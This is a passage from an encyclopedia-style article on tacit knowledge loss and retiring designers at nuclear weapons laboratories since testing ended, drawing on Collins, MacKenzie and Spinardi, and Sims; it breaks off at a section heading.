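# Tacit Knowledge Loss and Workforce Aging in Nuclear Weapons Laboratories

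## The weapons laboratories and the end of nuclear testing

Nuclear weapons laboratories design nuclear warheads and judge whether the ones already in service will work. The three in the United States are Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Britain has the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), and France has the military applications division of its atomic energy commission (CEA-DAM). Until the 1990s, all three countries relied on nuclear test explosions to settle their hardest questions about warheads. They then stopped testing but kept their warheads. The scientists who learned their trade by testing have been retiring ever since. A designer who was 30 at the last American test, in September 1992, turned 64 in 2026.

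How much a laboratory loses when such a person leaves depends on the kind of knowledge involved. Explicit knowledge is recorded in documents, drawings, data or software that others can copy without meeting the author. Tacit knowledge has not been, and perhaps cannot be, put into words, diagrams or code, so people pass it on mainly by working together.

### Who designs, who engineers, who builds

The Department of Defense sets the military requirements for US nuclear weapons and operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry them. The Department of Energy is responsible for the warheads through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency that Congress created in 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024) lists eight sites under NNSA: the three laboratories, four production plants and the former test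 site in Nevada.

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, was founded in 1943 and produced the first atomic bombs. Livermore, in California, opened in 1952 as a competitor. Both employ designers, the scientists responsible for the physics of a weapon and for judging whether changes to it matter, and each laboratory is responsible for particular types of warhead. Sandia, whose main site is in Albuquerque, engineers most of the parts around the nuclear components, including the electronics and safety devices, and the fit between a warhead and the missile or bomber that carries it. The plants make the hardware. Y-12 in Tennessee works with uranium, the Kansas City site supplies non-nuclear parts, Savannah River in South Carolina handles tritium, and Pantex in Texas assembles and disassembles warheads. Los Alamos, though a laboratory, also makes plutonium parts.

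The government owns these sites but contractors run them, so few of the people who understand warheads are civil servants. NNSA's budget request for 2027 covers salaries for 1,992 federal staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), whereas NNSA's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* counts more than 65,000 people at the laboratories and plants. A partnership that includes the University of California took over Los Alamos in 2018, a similar one took over Livermore in 2007, and a Honeywell subsidiary took over Sandia in 2017. When a contract changes hands, most of the staff stay and get a new employer.

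AWE handles all stages of warhead work, mainly at two sites in Berkshire: Aldermaston, for design and much of the manufacturing, and Burghfield, for assembly and disassembly. Private consortia ran it for the Ministry of Defence from 1993 until July 2021, when it became a company wholly owned by the ministry. CEA-DAM is part of a state research body and runs its own sites. It designs warheads at Bruyères-le-Châtel near Paris, makes the nuclear parts at Valduc in Burgundy, and engineers the complete warhead at a centre near Bordeaux. Unlike American designers, British and French designers have no rival laboratory under the same government to check their calculations.

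### Learning by testing

Before the testing moratoria, a designer's work followed a cycle that began with a proposal, usually to change an earlier device that had performed well. The designer simulated the weapon's behavior using large computer programs called codes, and colleagues checked the results for mistakes. The designer then predicted how the device would perform, above all its yield, the energy the explosion would release. Engineers and technicians built the device and, in the later decades, lowered it into a shaft in the Nevada desert along with instruments that had to send out their readings before the blast destroyed them.

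The designer then compared the readings with the prediction. Somebody had to explain any difference, and the explanation went into the next design and often into the code. This last step was important because the computers of the time could not model all the physics. Designers learned from experience which results to trust.

Weapons designers once had plenty of practice. The Congressional Research Service counts 1,054 American explosive tests from July 1945 to September 1992, or about one every sixteen days. Many of these tests had purposes other than trying out a new design, such as checking safety or measuring what an explosion does to military equipment. Still, a newcomer could watch several older colleagues take a device from design to test before taking charge of one. A test-experienced designer is one who took a design to a full nuclear test before testing stopped.

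Recruits can still read the archived measurements from those tests, but only the people who worked on the tests have the experience of committing to a prediction about one, getting it wrong, and finding out why.

### How testing stopped

| State | Last explosive test | Place | Tests in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 24 October 1990 | Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic | 715 |
| Britain | 26 November 1991 | Nevada | 45 |
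| United States | 23 September 1992 | Nevada | 1,054 |
| France | 27 January 1996 | Fangataufa, in the South Pacific | 210 |

The American total includes 24 joint tests with Britain, which the British total counts too.

The four states stopped testing separately and for different reasons. Mikhail Gorbachev announced a Soviet moratorium in October 1991, a year after the last Soviet test. In the United States, Congress imposed a nine-month pause in 1992, and the Clinton administration extended it the following year. Britain had tested only in Nevada since 1962, so the American pause ended British testing as well. France suspended its tests in 1992. It resumed them in 1995 under Jacques Chirac for a final series of six, partly to collect data for later simulation, and then closed its Pacific test site.

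French designers thus knew which tests would be their last and could plan them accordingly. American designers did not, because the 1992 law allowed a limited number of further tests after the pause, but the United States never conducted them.

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty then turned the separate pauses into a common rule. It bars its members from exploding nuclear devices for military or civilian purposes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and Clinton signed it on 24 September 1996. The treaty has 188 signatures but is still not in force, because nine states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, explains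 that the five nuclear powers that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty take the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Subcritical experiments, which stay below that point, remain permissible, and American scientists still conduct them.

### The position in December 2026

None of the four states had openly resumed explosive testing by early December 2026. The moratorium is nonetheless under heavy strain, most of it dating from the autumn of 2025, when President Trump directed the Department of War, as his administration calls the Department of Defense, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear because, as Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, that department does not test nuclear weapons, while the Department of Energy tests them all the time by means other than nuclear explosions.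 Later remarks by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify this.

Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). In the most specific charge, American officials say China set off a small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. NNSA (2026) describes the event as a "decoupled" test, one in a large underground chamber that muffles the shock reaching distant instruments. Kimball considers the seismic data from the treaty's monitoring network and from civilian stations inconclusive, and nobody can demand an inspection of the site because the treaty is not in force. The accusation may be right, but outsiders currently have no way to settle it.

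There is little public sign of American preparations for an explosive test. NNSA's budget request for 2027 is its largest ever, but ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026) found no money in it assigned to nuclear testing. In September, *Rusia ante preparativos de EE.UU. para ensayos nucleares* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, carried Moscow's talk of American "preparations". The budget request does not support that talk, although it was published in April and cannot rule out a later decision. On 30 September NNSA set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve detection of other countries' hidden nuclear tests.

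Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the international organisations in Vienna, said in an interview that Russia intends to observe its moratorium on nuclear testing but would respond in kind to a test by the United States or another state. Кашеварова (2026) reported his remarks in *Ульянов* on 15 November 2026.

One objection to resuming nuclear tests, raised by specialists who spoke to Losey (2025) for *Experts*, is that other states would follow an American test with their own and so catch up on what the Americans already know. The test counts partly support this. The United States has conducted 1,054 tests and China has acknowledged 45, so a new test would probably teach Chinese designers more than American ones.

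### Stewardship, life extension and certification

After full nuclear tests stopped, the laboratories needed other evidence that a warhead would work. The American stockpile stewardship programme maintains and assesses warheads using experiments and simulation. Staff take sample warheads out of service and examine them for signs of ageing. They also fly copies without nuclear material on the real missiles and aircraft, study materials under extreme pressure and heat, and use the results to check the simulation codes, which now run on some of the world's fastest computers.

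A life extension programme rebuilds an existing type of warhead so it can stay in service longer. Engineers and scientists decide whether to reuse, refurbish or replace each component. A replacement may come from a different factory or contain a slightly different material, and a designer then has to judge whether the difference matters.

Certification is a laboratory's formal judgment that a warhead will work as required. Before 1992, laboratories could base that judgment on a recent nuclear test. Since then, they have relied on old test data, new experiments, computer codes and the opinion of the people who interpret them.

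How well stewardship works is disputed. NNSA says it has "extraordinary confidence" in its ability to certify the stockpile, but it is assessing its own work, and it concedes that maintaining warheads is much harder than it was during the Cold War. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress and successive administrations have at times argued over whether stewardship is enough. *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA’s ‘business as usual’* (Salem, 2026) reports that Brandon Williams, who heads NNSA, called the scientific work of stewardship essential but said it came "at the expense of production". Williams has reason to stress this, since he has a very large budget for factories to defend, but his comment suggests that the plants, too, went without practice while the laboratories had new science to do.

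The workload is now growing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2027 budget request is $32.8 billion, 29% above the previous year's regular funding, and NNSA is running seven warhead modernisation programmes at once. Some of this work involves new warheads rather than rebuilt old types. NNSA says these also need no explosive test, because they draw on advanced simulation and decades of knowledge from past testing. That reasoning depends on the laboratories still having this knowledge.

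### The worry

Most American warheads date from the 1970s and 1980s, and the people who built them did not expect them to last indefinitely. By NNSA's count, an average of about 28 years have passed since a warhead was built or last refurbished. As warheads age, their materials change and suppliers go out of business, and designers must judge whether each change matters. In 1985, a designer making that judgment had probably seen a nuclear test in Nevada resolve a similar question. A growing share of today's designers have never tested a weapon. Nobody may test the warheads now, and the simulation code may contain adjustments that a retired colleague made for reasons that seemed obvious at the time. British and French designers face much the same problem, with far fewer past tests to consult.

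The retirement of older staff will cause the laboratories little more than inconvenience if nearly everything they knew is in the archives and the codes. But if much of that knowledge was tacit, the laboratories' judgments could get worse for years without anyone noticing, because there are no nuclear tests to reveal mistakes.

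## What designers know that is not written down

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge. His slogan in *The Tacit Dimension* (1967) was "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a face they know from a million others but usually cannot explain how. Thornton (2013) points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that the slogan leaves open in what sense people cannot tell what they know. They may never be able to put the knowledge into words, or they may be able to put only some of it into words at any one time. The difference matters to a laboratory whose staff are retiring, because colleagues can still collect what a person has merely failed to tell them.

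In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Harry Collins, a British sociologist who has studied working scientists since about 1970, defines tacit knowledge to include both knowledge and abilities, whether they cannot be written down or merely have not been. His practical test is whether people pass the knowledge on in writing or only through personal contact, whatever is going on in the knower's head.

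### Three reasons why something stays unwritten

Some of what experts know could be written down but has not been. An expert may be guarding a trick of the trade, or a journal may not have room for the details. Or the expert may not realise that a newcomer needs to be told something, and the newcomer may not know to ask. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge, and in his reply to reviewers, *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he describes it as tacit "for no deep reason". Once somebody asks the right question, the expert can usually write down the answer. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, focuses on this kind because it shows how blurred the line between tacit and explicit can be. The line is even less clear in a weapons laboratory, where a designer may have written everything down in a document that the person who needs it is not cleared to read.

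Other knowledge could be written down, but only with great effort. An experimenter may perform a step in a particular way without realising that it matters, and a visitor may pick up the habit without either of them noticing. Discovering that the step is important, so that someone can write it down, may take a research project. Bodily skills are also in this category, because Collins thinks science can in principle describe them. Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle, in which a rider who tips by an angle α at speed v must steer along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. The formula might help a robot, but no human being can ride by it, so even a complete written account can be useless to a learner.

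Finally, some knowledge may be impossible to write down. Collins's main candidate is collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by living or working in a group, as they acquire a language. Machines can do much of a master baker's work, for example, but Collins thinks they cannot judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. Some scientists and philosophers expect brain research to explain such abilities eventually. Collins doubts it but does not rule it out, though he says nobody can foresee how it would be done.

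A learner cannot easily tell these cases apart, because in each the documents are not enough and time with an expert helps. Collins adds that the cases mostly occur together and admits that his earlier writings mixed them up.

### The laser that nobody could build from the journals

The classic evidence is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which followed physicists trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated the TEA laser in 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. TEA stands for "transversely excited atmospheric", which refers to the direction of the electrical discharge and the pressure of the gas. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

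In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, even when these included unpublished reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had been in touch with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

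Some lasers failed because a wire was too long. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalls that physicists working from a circuit diagram naturally stood a large, heavy capacitor on the bench. This lengthened the wire to the top electrode, and the added inductance (the tendency of a circuit to resist changes in current) stopped the laser from working. Physicists who had visited a successful laboratory copied the awkward metal frame they had seen there, which held the capacitor close to the electrode. In the early days, many of them did not know why it helped.

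The experts could also mislead. One laboratory handed over the equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which the recipients found impossible. Meanwhile, another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that the groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to one another.

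Secrecy explains some of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it. British university groups, who saw each other as competitors, answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. But attempts also failed after visits where nobody hid anything, because the successful laboratories did not fully understand their own machines. One physicist had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked.

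The study does not prove that some scientific knowledge cannot be written down, though it is often taken as proof. Collins now says that much of what the laser builders had to learn was relational, and so could have been written down once somebody knew what to write. Even in 1974 he mentioned a recent article with scale drawings, coordinates and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory had decided to build from it, and began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances.

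Thornton objects instead that if nobody knew the short wire mattered, it is hard to see whose knowledge it was, since the physicists had copied something that happened to work. He may be right that "knowledge" is the wrong word, but the distinction would not help a laboratory much. A habit that works for unknown reasons can disappear when the staff change, and nobody will think to record it.

The laser builders could all tell whether a laser worked, because its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. Warhead designers have had no comparable check since full nuclear tests stopped.

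### Two ways to detect tacit knowledge

Researchers usually infer that knowledge is tacit when experts cannot state the rules they follow or when other people cannot repeat the work from the documents.

Experts' accounts of how they learned what they know are unreliable. Collins warned against simply asking scientists where their tacit knowledge came from, and quoted a physicist who said that many people forget within six months who gave them an idea. An expert who cannot state a rule today might be able to after a month of trying, or with a better interviewer. Experts also gain standing, and sometimes job security, from the belief that nobody can replace them.

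Failed copying is stronger evidence, but copies can fail for many reasons, such as the wrong equipment, a poor specimen or clumsy hands. Collins's study of sapphire shows how hard it can be to separate these. Physicists at Moscow State University had reported that their sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, went on "ringing" for an extraordinarily long time. The usual measure of this is the quality factor, or Q, and they had measured values of up to 400 million. For about 20 years, nobody in the West measured a Q above roughly 50 million. The Russians may have had a better technique, or just better crystals.

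A group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow, but the measurements still fell short. He left a crystal behind, and over three weeks the Glasgow group tried 20 ways of suspending it without measuring a Q above about 20 million. He then checked his notebooks and told them the crystal was not as good as he had said. In June 1999 he came back with another, and after a week's work they measured a Q of more than 100 million. They soon did the same with a crystal grown in America, and one of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

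The physicist got the Stanford result with neither the teacher nor a Russian crystal, so a large part of the earlier difficulty must have been technique. But the group had also lost three weeks to the bad crystal, and an observer who stopped watching at that point could easily have blamed the whole failure on missing tacit knowledge.

### Interviews at the weapons laboratories

Outsiders cannot test whether the files are sufficient by asking a university group to build a warhead from them, so the main evidence about designers' knowledge is what they say about their own work. The fullest collection is in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists of technology. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired laboratory staff, almost all from Los Alamos and Livermore, including designers and computing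 specialists who supported the codes. The interviews ran from April 1989 to December 1991, when American designers could still conduct nuclear tests.

MacKenzie and Spinardi had no security clearance and did not ask for one, so they kept to unclassified matters and sought no information about the design of particular weapons. They could still discuss in some detail how designers work and what they rely on. They started with people already well known outside the laboratories and asked interviewees to suggest others, and they say the sample leans towards senior figures. Everyone they wanted to quote saw the quotation first, and three people refused permission.

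These methods are suited to learning how designers see their own work, but they cannot establish whether the designers are right, because the interviewers could not check what they heard against a code, a drawing or a test record.

### Knowing which results to trust

By the late 1980s a designer had many computer codes to choose from, typically with 100,000 to a million lines each. The physics behind them was mostly well established but hard to apply to a real object. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that you "can't even write down all the relevant equations, much less solve them". Another said that the codes explained 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50 percent.

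Designers would not use a new code until it could reproduce earlier test results. Even then, measurements almost never matched predictions exactly, and a prediction counted as "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 percent of it. Sometimes a code gave the right yield and nobody knew why. That also worried designers, because instruments mostly recorded the combined result of everything that happened in a very short time. Several models could fit the same measurement, and one of them might give badly wrong predictions for the next weapon.

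Designers bridged this gap with what they called "judgment". They used it to decide which parts of a code to believe, which approximations to make when writing one, and how much to worry about temperature, ageing or an irregularity in manufacture. Several called their work an art. Newcomers learned judgment by working beside senior designers, who reviewed their calculations and their reading of test results.

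Designers also exercised judgment as a group. Colleagues intensively reviewed every design before it went into production, and competition for tests was fierce. One Livermore designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule, and that he had seen men cry over the reaction to theirs. A young designer who sat through these reviews would have learned which arguments experienced people found convincing, and much of that would never appear in a report on the winning design.

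Much of the designers' routine work concerned small flaws. A warhead's thousands of parts pick up nicks and scratches during manufacture and assembly, and discarding or fully testing every marked part would cost too much. The plants therefore reported defects to the laboratories, where designers decided whether each one mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled about 150 to 200 such requests per weapon system per month. Their task seems very similar to the baker's judgment of an acceptable loaf, although a designer's mistake might stay hidden for years.

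Plant workers also had unwritten knowledge. For one manufacturing step, staff had tried several instruments for checking a metal surface and found none as good as the human eye. Livermore managers told Congress in 1987 that documentation had "never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication" and that plant workers learned to fill the gaps. They added that specifying everything would be "an infinite task", an objection to the effort required as much as a claim that it was impossible.

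The same doubt applies to the best-known story in the interviews. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook of weapons design, and gave up. "It's too dynamic," he said. MacKenzie and Spinardi treat this as a sign that the knowledge could not be codified, and it may be. But "dynamic" could also mean that the subject was changing faster than he could write, in which case a bigger team might have finished the book, or he might have finished it himself if the subject had changed more slowly. One failed attempt does not settle the question, and the laboratories later made much larger efforts to record what their experts knew.

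The designers also had a motive for saying that their judgment depended on testing, since the laboratories were resisting a test ban when the interviews took place. The Livermore report to Congress was part of that campaign. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this problem but give two reasons for believing the designers. The minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Neither did the computing specialists, who might have gained by claiming that the codes were enough, and some of whom gave good reasons why they were not. Because people with different interests agreed on the main point, it is hard to dismiss as lobbying.

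It is less certain how much depended on judgment. Most of the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error. The physics of simpler designs is more forgiving, and the need for experienced judgment is more open to dispute. Codes have also improved greatly since 1991, so calculation may now answer some questions that once required a designer's judgment, though the interviews do not show how many.

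### How long it took to train a designer

A new designer needed about five years to become useful, even with a background in the relevant physics, and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Few people got that far. One estimate put the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s at about fifty, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another gave about forty at Livermore and thirty at Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that by 1994 their interviewees would have given much lower numbers.

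These figures are recollections from very few people. The ten-year estimate, the count of seventy designers, the remark about codes explaining 50 to 95 percent of the phenomena and the story of the textbook all come from one Livermore interviewee, Art Hudgins. The five-year estimate and the count of fifty came from Los Alamos and support parts of his account. Nobody seems to have checked the training times against personnel records, and senior designers decided for themselves what "fully trained" meant.

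MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that knowledge held by so few people could die out, and that nuclear weapons might in a sense be uninvented. Their older interviewees had already seen confidence in untested calculations grow during the short testing pause of 1958 to 1961. If training takes about ten years, as estimated, the last Americans to complete it before testing stopped joined the laboratories in about 1982.

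## The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

Uninvention is the loss of the knowledge needed to make a technology, so that making it again would be closer to reinventing than to copying. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 that this could happen to nuclear weapons, and MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reprinted their article almost unchanged. The argument has four premises:

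1. Designing and making nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
2. Tacit knowledge passes from one person to another only through shared practice.
3. If people stopped designing and making the weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, nobody with the tacit knowledge would be left.
4. Anyone who then wanted the weapons back could not simply copy the surviving drawings, instructions and hardware, and would in effect have to reinvent them.

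The claim is more modest than "uninvention" suggests. MacKenzie and Spinardi asked what would happen to the knowledge if states stopped making nuclear weapons for two generations. They did not predict that states would stop, or argue that they should. They also did not expect anyone to forget that nuclear weapons are possible, and they accepted that much of the explicit knowledge is now permanently public.

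### The view that the discovery "cannot be undone"

Most people who write about nuclear weapons assume that the knowledge of how to build them is permanent. In *Living with Nuclear Weapons* (1983), the Harvard Nuclear Study Group, made up of American defence and international relations scholars, wrote that the discovery of nuclear weapons, like the discovery of fire, "cannot be undone". The group thought that even if states destroyed every arsenal, people would still know how to reinvent the weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that this assumes the knowledge would survive intact.

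The two sides start from different views of science. In the traditional view, scientific knowledge is impersonal and cumulative. Scientists publish a result, anyone with the right training can use it, and once enough copies exist, only a social catastrophe could destroy it. MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on a newer view, in which much of what scientists know belongs to particular people in particular places. Skills decay without practice and are lost if nobody new learns them.

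Their example of a lost skill is flint knapping, or shaping stone tools by striking off flakes. Industrial societies lost it long ago, and some modern archaeologists, working without teachers or instructions, believe they have recovered it. They could sometimes fit the waste flakes back around a finished tool and see how its maker had worked, but they still cannot be sure that they work as their ancestors did.

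The example partly supports both sides. The skill came back, as the Harvard group would expect, but recovering it took a lot of work, and the archaeologists may have developed a different skill that produces similar tools. That difference wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted a sharp stone, but it would matter a great deal to a laboratory that needs a replacement part to behave like the one used in a nuclear test.

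### How well the premises hold up

A weak form of the first premise is well supported. Besides their interviews, MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the history of wartime Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague that once the nuclear material was available, assembling a bomb would be "easy and obvious". The first plan for the laboratory, in the autumn of 1942, allowed for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, and much of the unforeseen work was practical engineering.

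But a job can be enormous without requiring tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the physicists may have lacked only explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering. They think the historical record suggests otherwise, but they admit that historians had not studied it with this question in mind. They also warn against assuming that the wartime experience still applies, because people have since written down some of what was then tacit, or built it into machines and software. Weapons work almost certainly needs some tacit knowledge, but nobody has measured how much, and the amount has probably changed since the 1940s.

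The second premise is too strong. It does not hold for what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which an interviewer can collect while the expert is alive. People can also acquire tacit knowledge without a teacher, by trial and error, as the first bomb designers had to. The premise is most convincing for skills that experts cannot describe, because a learner without a teacher must rediscover them slowly.

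For the third premise, MacKenzie and Spinardi offer two generations as a round figure, without deriving it from data. Simple arithmetic suggests that the figure is reasonable. A designer who had just finished training at 35 when the work stopped would be 65 after thirty years and could still teach a successor. After sixty years, the designer would be 95 and probably unable to teach.

The bigger difficulty is that the argument requires a break in both production and design, which no established nuclear power has had. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992 but kept paying thousands of people to examine, repair and model its warheads. The 34 years since then test only the narrower idea that designers' judgment gets worse when they can no longer check it against explosions.

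On the fourth premise, MacKenzie and Spinardi say that re-creating tacit knowledge is not necessarily easier than creating it the first time. But they give three reasons why it might be easier for nuclear weapons.

### Why rebuilding might be easier than inventing

Reinventing nuclear weapons would be easier than inventing them was, partly because everybody now knows that they work. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare this to a child who has seen an older brother or sister ride a bicycle. The child still has to learn to ride, but will not conclude after a few falls that riding is impossible. Before 1945 the German and Soviet governments doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify the cost. After Hiroshima the Soviet Union moved from a modest research effort to an all-out programme. Later programmes also knew which general approaches had succeeded, so they could concentrate their money and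 staff on fewer approaches.

Related skills would also survive outside the weapons laboratories. Engineers in the nuclear power industry handle some of the same materials and solve some similar problems, and ordinary military and industrial work uses other relevant skills. In South Africa, foreign cooperation on nuclear power did not directly help the weapons programme, but it made the country's nuclear engineers and technicians more competent. A world that gave up nuclear weapons but kept nuclear power would keep part of the knowledge in daily use, however long the break in weapons work lasted.

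Finally, there may be simpler routes to a weapon. Every well-documented programme since 1945 treated its first bomb as a step towards a more sophisticated arsenal, and so may have done more work than a crude weapon requires. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group could build a bomb if it obtained the nuclear material. Edward Teller, a co-founder of the Livermore laboratory, called that a myth. Taylor later co-authored an analysis that put more emphasis on the skills such a group would need. MacKenzie and Spinardi knew of nobody who had tried a simpler route, but they did not rule out that one could work.

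Because of these qualifications, they concluded that losing tacit knowledge would not be enough to uninvent the bomb. Governments would also have to control fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs) and stop wanting the weapons. They quote the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who thought that nuclear weapons would stop spreading only when nations believed they were safer without them.

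In this fuller version, the need for tacit knowledge slows rebuilding, perhaps by enough for other countries to notice the effort. MacKenzie and Spinardi imagine a disarmed world with open borders and capable intelligence agencies, in which inspectors discover a secret programme while its staff are still learning. They do not estimate the delay, because the time a programme takes also depends on its money, urgency and supply of material. A delay is easier to defend than full uninvention, since it requires only that inexperienced people work more slowly than experienced ones.

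### Losing the knowledge while keeping the weapons

Governments could uninvent nuclear weapons deliberately, by disarming and letting the skills die, but MacKenzie and Spinardi thought accidental uninvention more likely. In that case, the weapons stay in service while the people who understand them retire, and their successors never get the practice they need to acquire the same skills.

Some laboratory staff shared this fear. In 1993 Los Alamos marked its fiftieth anniversary by bringing together 22 leading current and retired staff to discuss its future. One participant found it "scary" that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, especially if the designs were their own or they wanted to please somebody in Washington. The discussion included the suggestion that if the laboratories could not test, the United States should consider giving up its ability to design and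 certify nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi found no dissent from this suggestion in the published record.

In accidental uninvention, unlike the deliberate kind, the staff still have the weapons, which they can take apart and examine, along with the files, the codes and a budget. But they may lose the ability to tell whether a change in an old warhead matters. Another senior figure at Los Alamos imagined a team, twenty years on, finding that a stored weapon had changed in appearance and calling the laboratory to ask whether it was still safe and would still work. He wondered whether the team could rely on the answer, and MacKenzie and Spinardi said they could not tell.

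The three qualifications are much less reassuring here. Knowing that nuclear weapons are possible does not help anyone judge whether a particular old warhead will work. A simpler way to build a crude bomb does not help staff maintain sophisticated ones. Civil industry can supply people who understand how materials age, but it has never had to predict how an aged part would perform in a nuclear explosion.

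Designers became too confident in their calculations during the testing pause of 1958 to 1961. A nuclear test after the pause showed that they had severely underestimated one effect of ageing, which cast doubt on many of the weapons in the stockpile. They found the mistake because they could test again. The pause had lasted only three years, and most of the experienced people were still available when it ended.

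MacKenzie and Spinardi also expected the laboratories to shift from developing new weapons to maintaining old ones. That broadly described American practice for a long time, but it is less accurate in 2026 because the United States is again working on new warheads. If that work continues, the break in designing new weapons will have lasted roughly one generation, short enough for a few people from the testing era to have advised the new designers.

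### Replies from inside the laboratories

By the mid-2000s, people who had worked inside the laboratories could compare the prediction with more than a decade of experience. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), a Sandia report by an anthropologist who had spent six years studying Los Alamos, records plenty of anxiety among weapons staff, who joked that they were relics and dinosaurs. "I mean, how do you save a dying culture?" asked one senior engineer, whose office was full of souvenirs from twenty years of nuclear tests. He doubted that younger colleagues could carry out a test if asked.

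Yet the anthropologist judged the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy". Many of the most experienced people had left, but nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the American deterrent. Congress was even considering a new weapon, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which the laboratories planned to certify without a nuclear test.

*TRUTH is Generated HERE* explains this by treating the laboratories as communities of practice, groups whose members share tasks, tools, stories and a sense of why the work matters. Newcomers learn both techniques and how to belong. Staff who believed nuclear deterrence was essential had a strong reason to find new ways of understanding their weapons when testing stopped, and they spent the next decade doing so. This motive, about which MacKenzie and Spinardi had said little, helps explain why the laboratories did not simply decline.

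The absence of an open challenge, however, is weak evidence that the laboratories have retained their knowledge. Outsiders lack the clearance and data to mount a challenge, and insiders were also confident during the testing pause of 1958 to 1961. A cohesive community may pass on good judgment or just a shared belief that its judgment is good, and without nuclear tests its members would have trouble telling which.

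Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, responded to the uninvention argument in 2007 by arguing that weapons knowledge is spread over many specialties and that designers hold only some of it. Designers depend on engineers, materials specialists and others whose skills they lack. If Sims is right, the retirement of the last test-experienced designers would be a serious loss, but a great deal of weapons knowledge would remain.

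The specialists can, however, lose the ability to work together. Sims called this ability transactional knowledge, which means knowing how to work with specialists whose knowledge you do not share. Suppose a designer wants a part that an engineer thinks nobody can make reliably. The designer can settle the matter without learning engineering, but needs a sense of which objections are firm and which design features can change without harm. People acquire that sense through many such disputes, and they can lose it through lack of practice even if they remain excellent designers and engineers.

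Sims's evidence was that designers and engineers were having to relearn how to compromise with each other, although both groups were still there and still knew their own subjects. Transactional knowledge is largely tacit, so Sims agreed with MacKenzie and Spinardi that important tacit knowledge could be lost, but he thought the loss was in how specialists work together rather than within each specialty. This loss may also be harder to notice. A manager could find every specialty staffed and its records in order, and learn of the problem only when the specialists next had to produce something together.

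Sims also pointed out that the laboratories were gaining knowledge. Work on ageing weapons taught staff things that designers in the testing years had little reason to learn, because those designers expected newer weapons to replace their own. He therefore thought that weapons knowledge changes more than it vanishes. On this account, retirements alone would not uninvent the bomb. Work on weapons would have to stop altogether, long enough for people to lose both the separate skills and the habit of combining them.

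His point about specialties corrects the emphasis of the original argument but does not overturn it. MacKenzie and Spinardi had themselves described the first bombs as the work of a complex organisation rather than of individuals, and reported unwritten skills among plant workers. His point about new knowledge is a more serious challenge, but new knowledge can replace old knowledge only where it can be used to answer the same question. Today's staff may understand far better than their predecessors how a material changes over forty years, yet be less able to judge whether the change would keep a weapon from exploding as designed.

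### Who gained from the alarm

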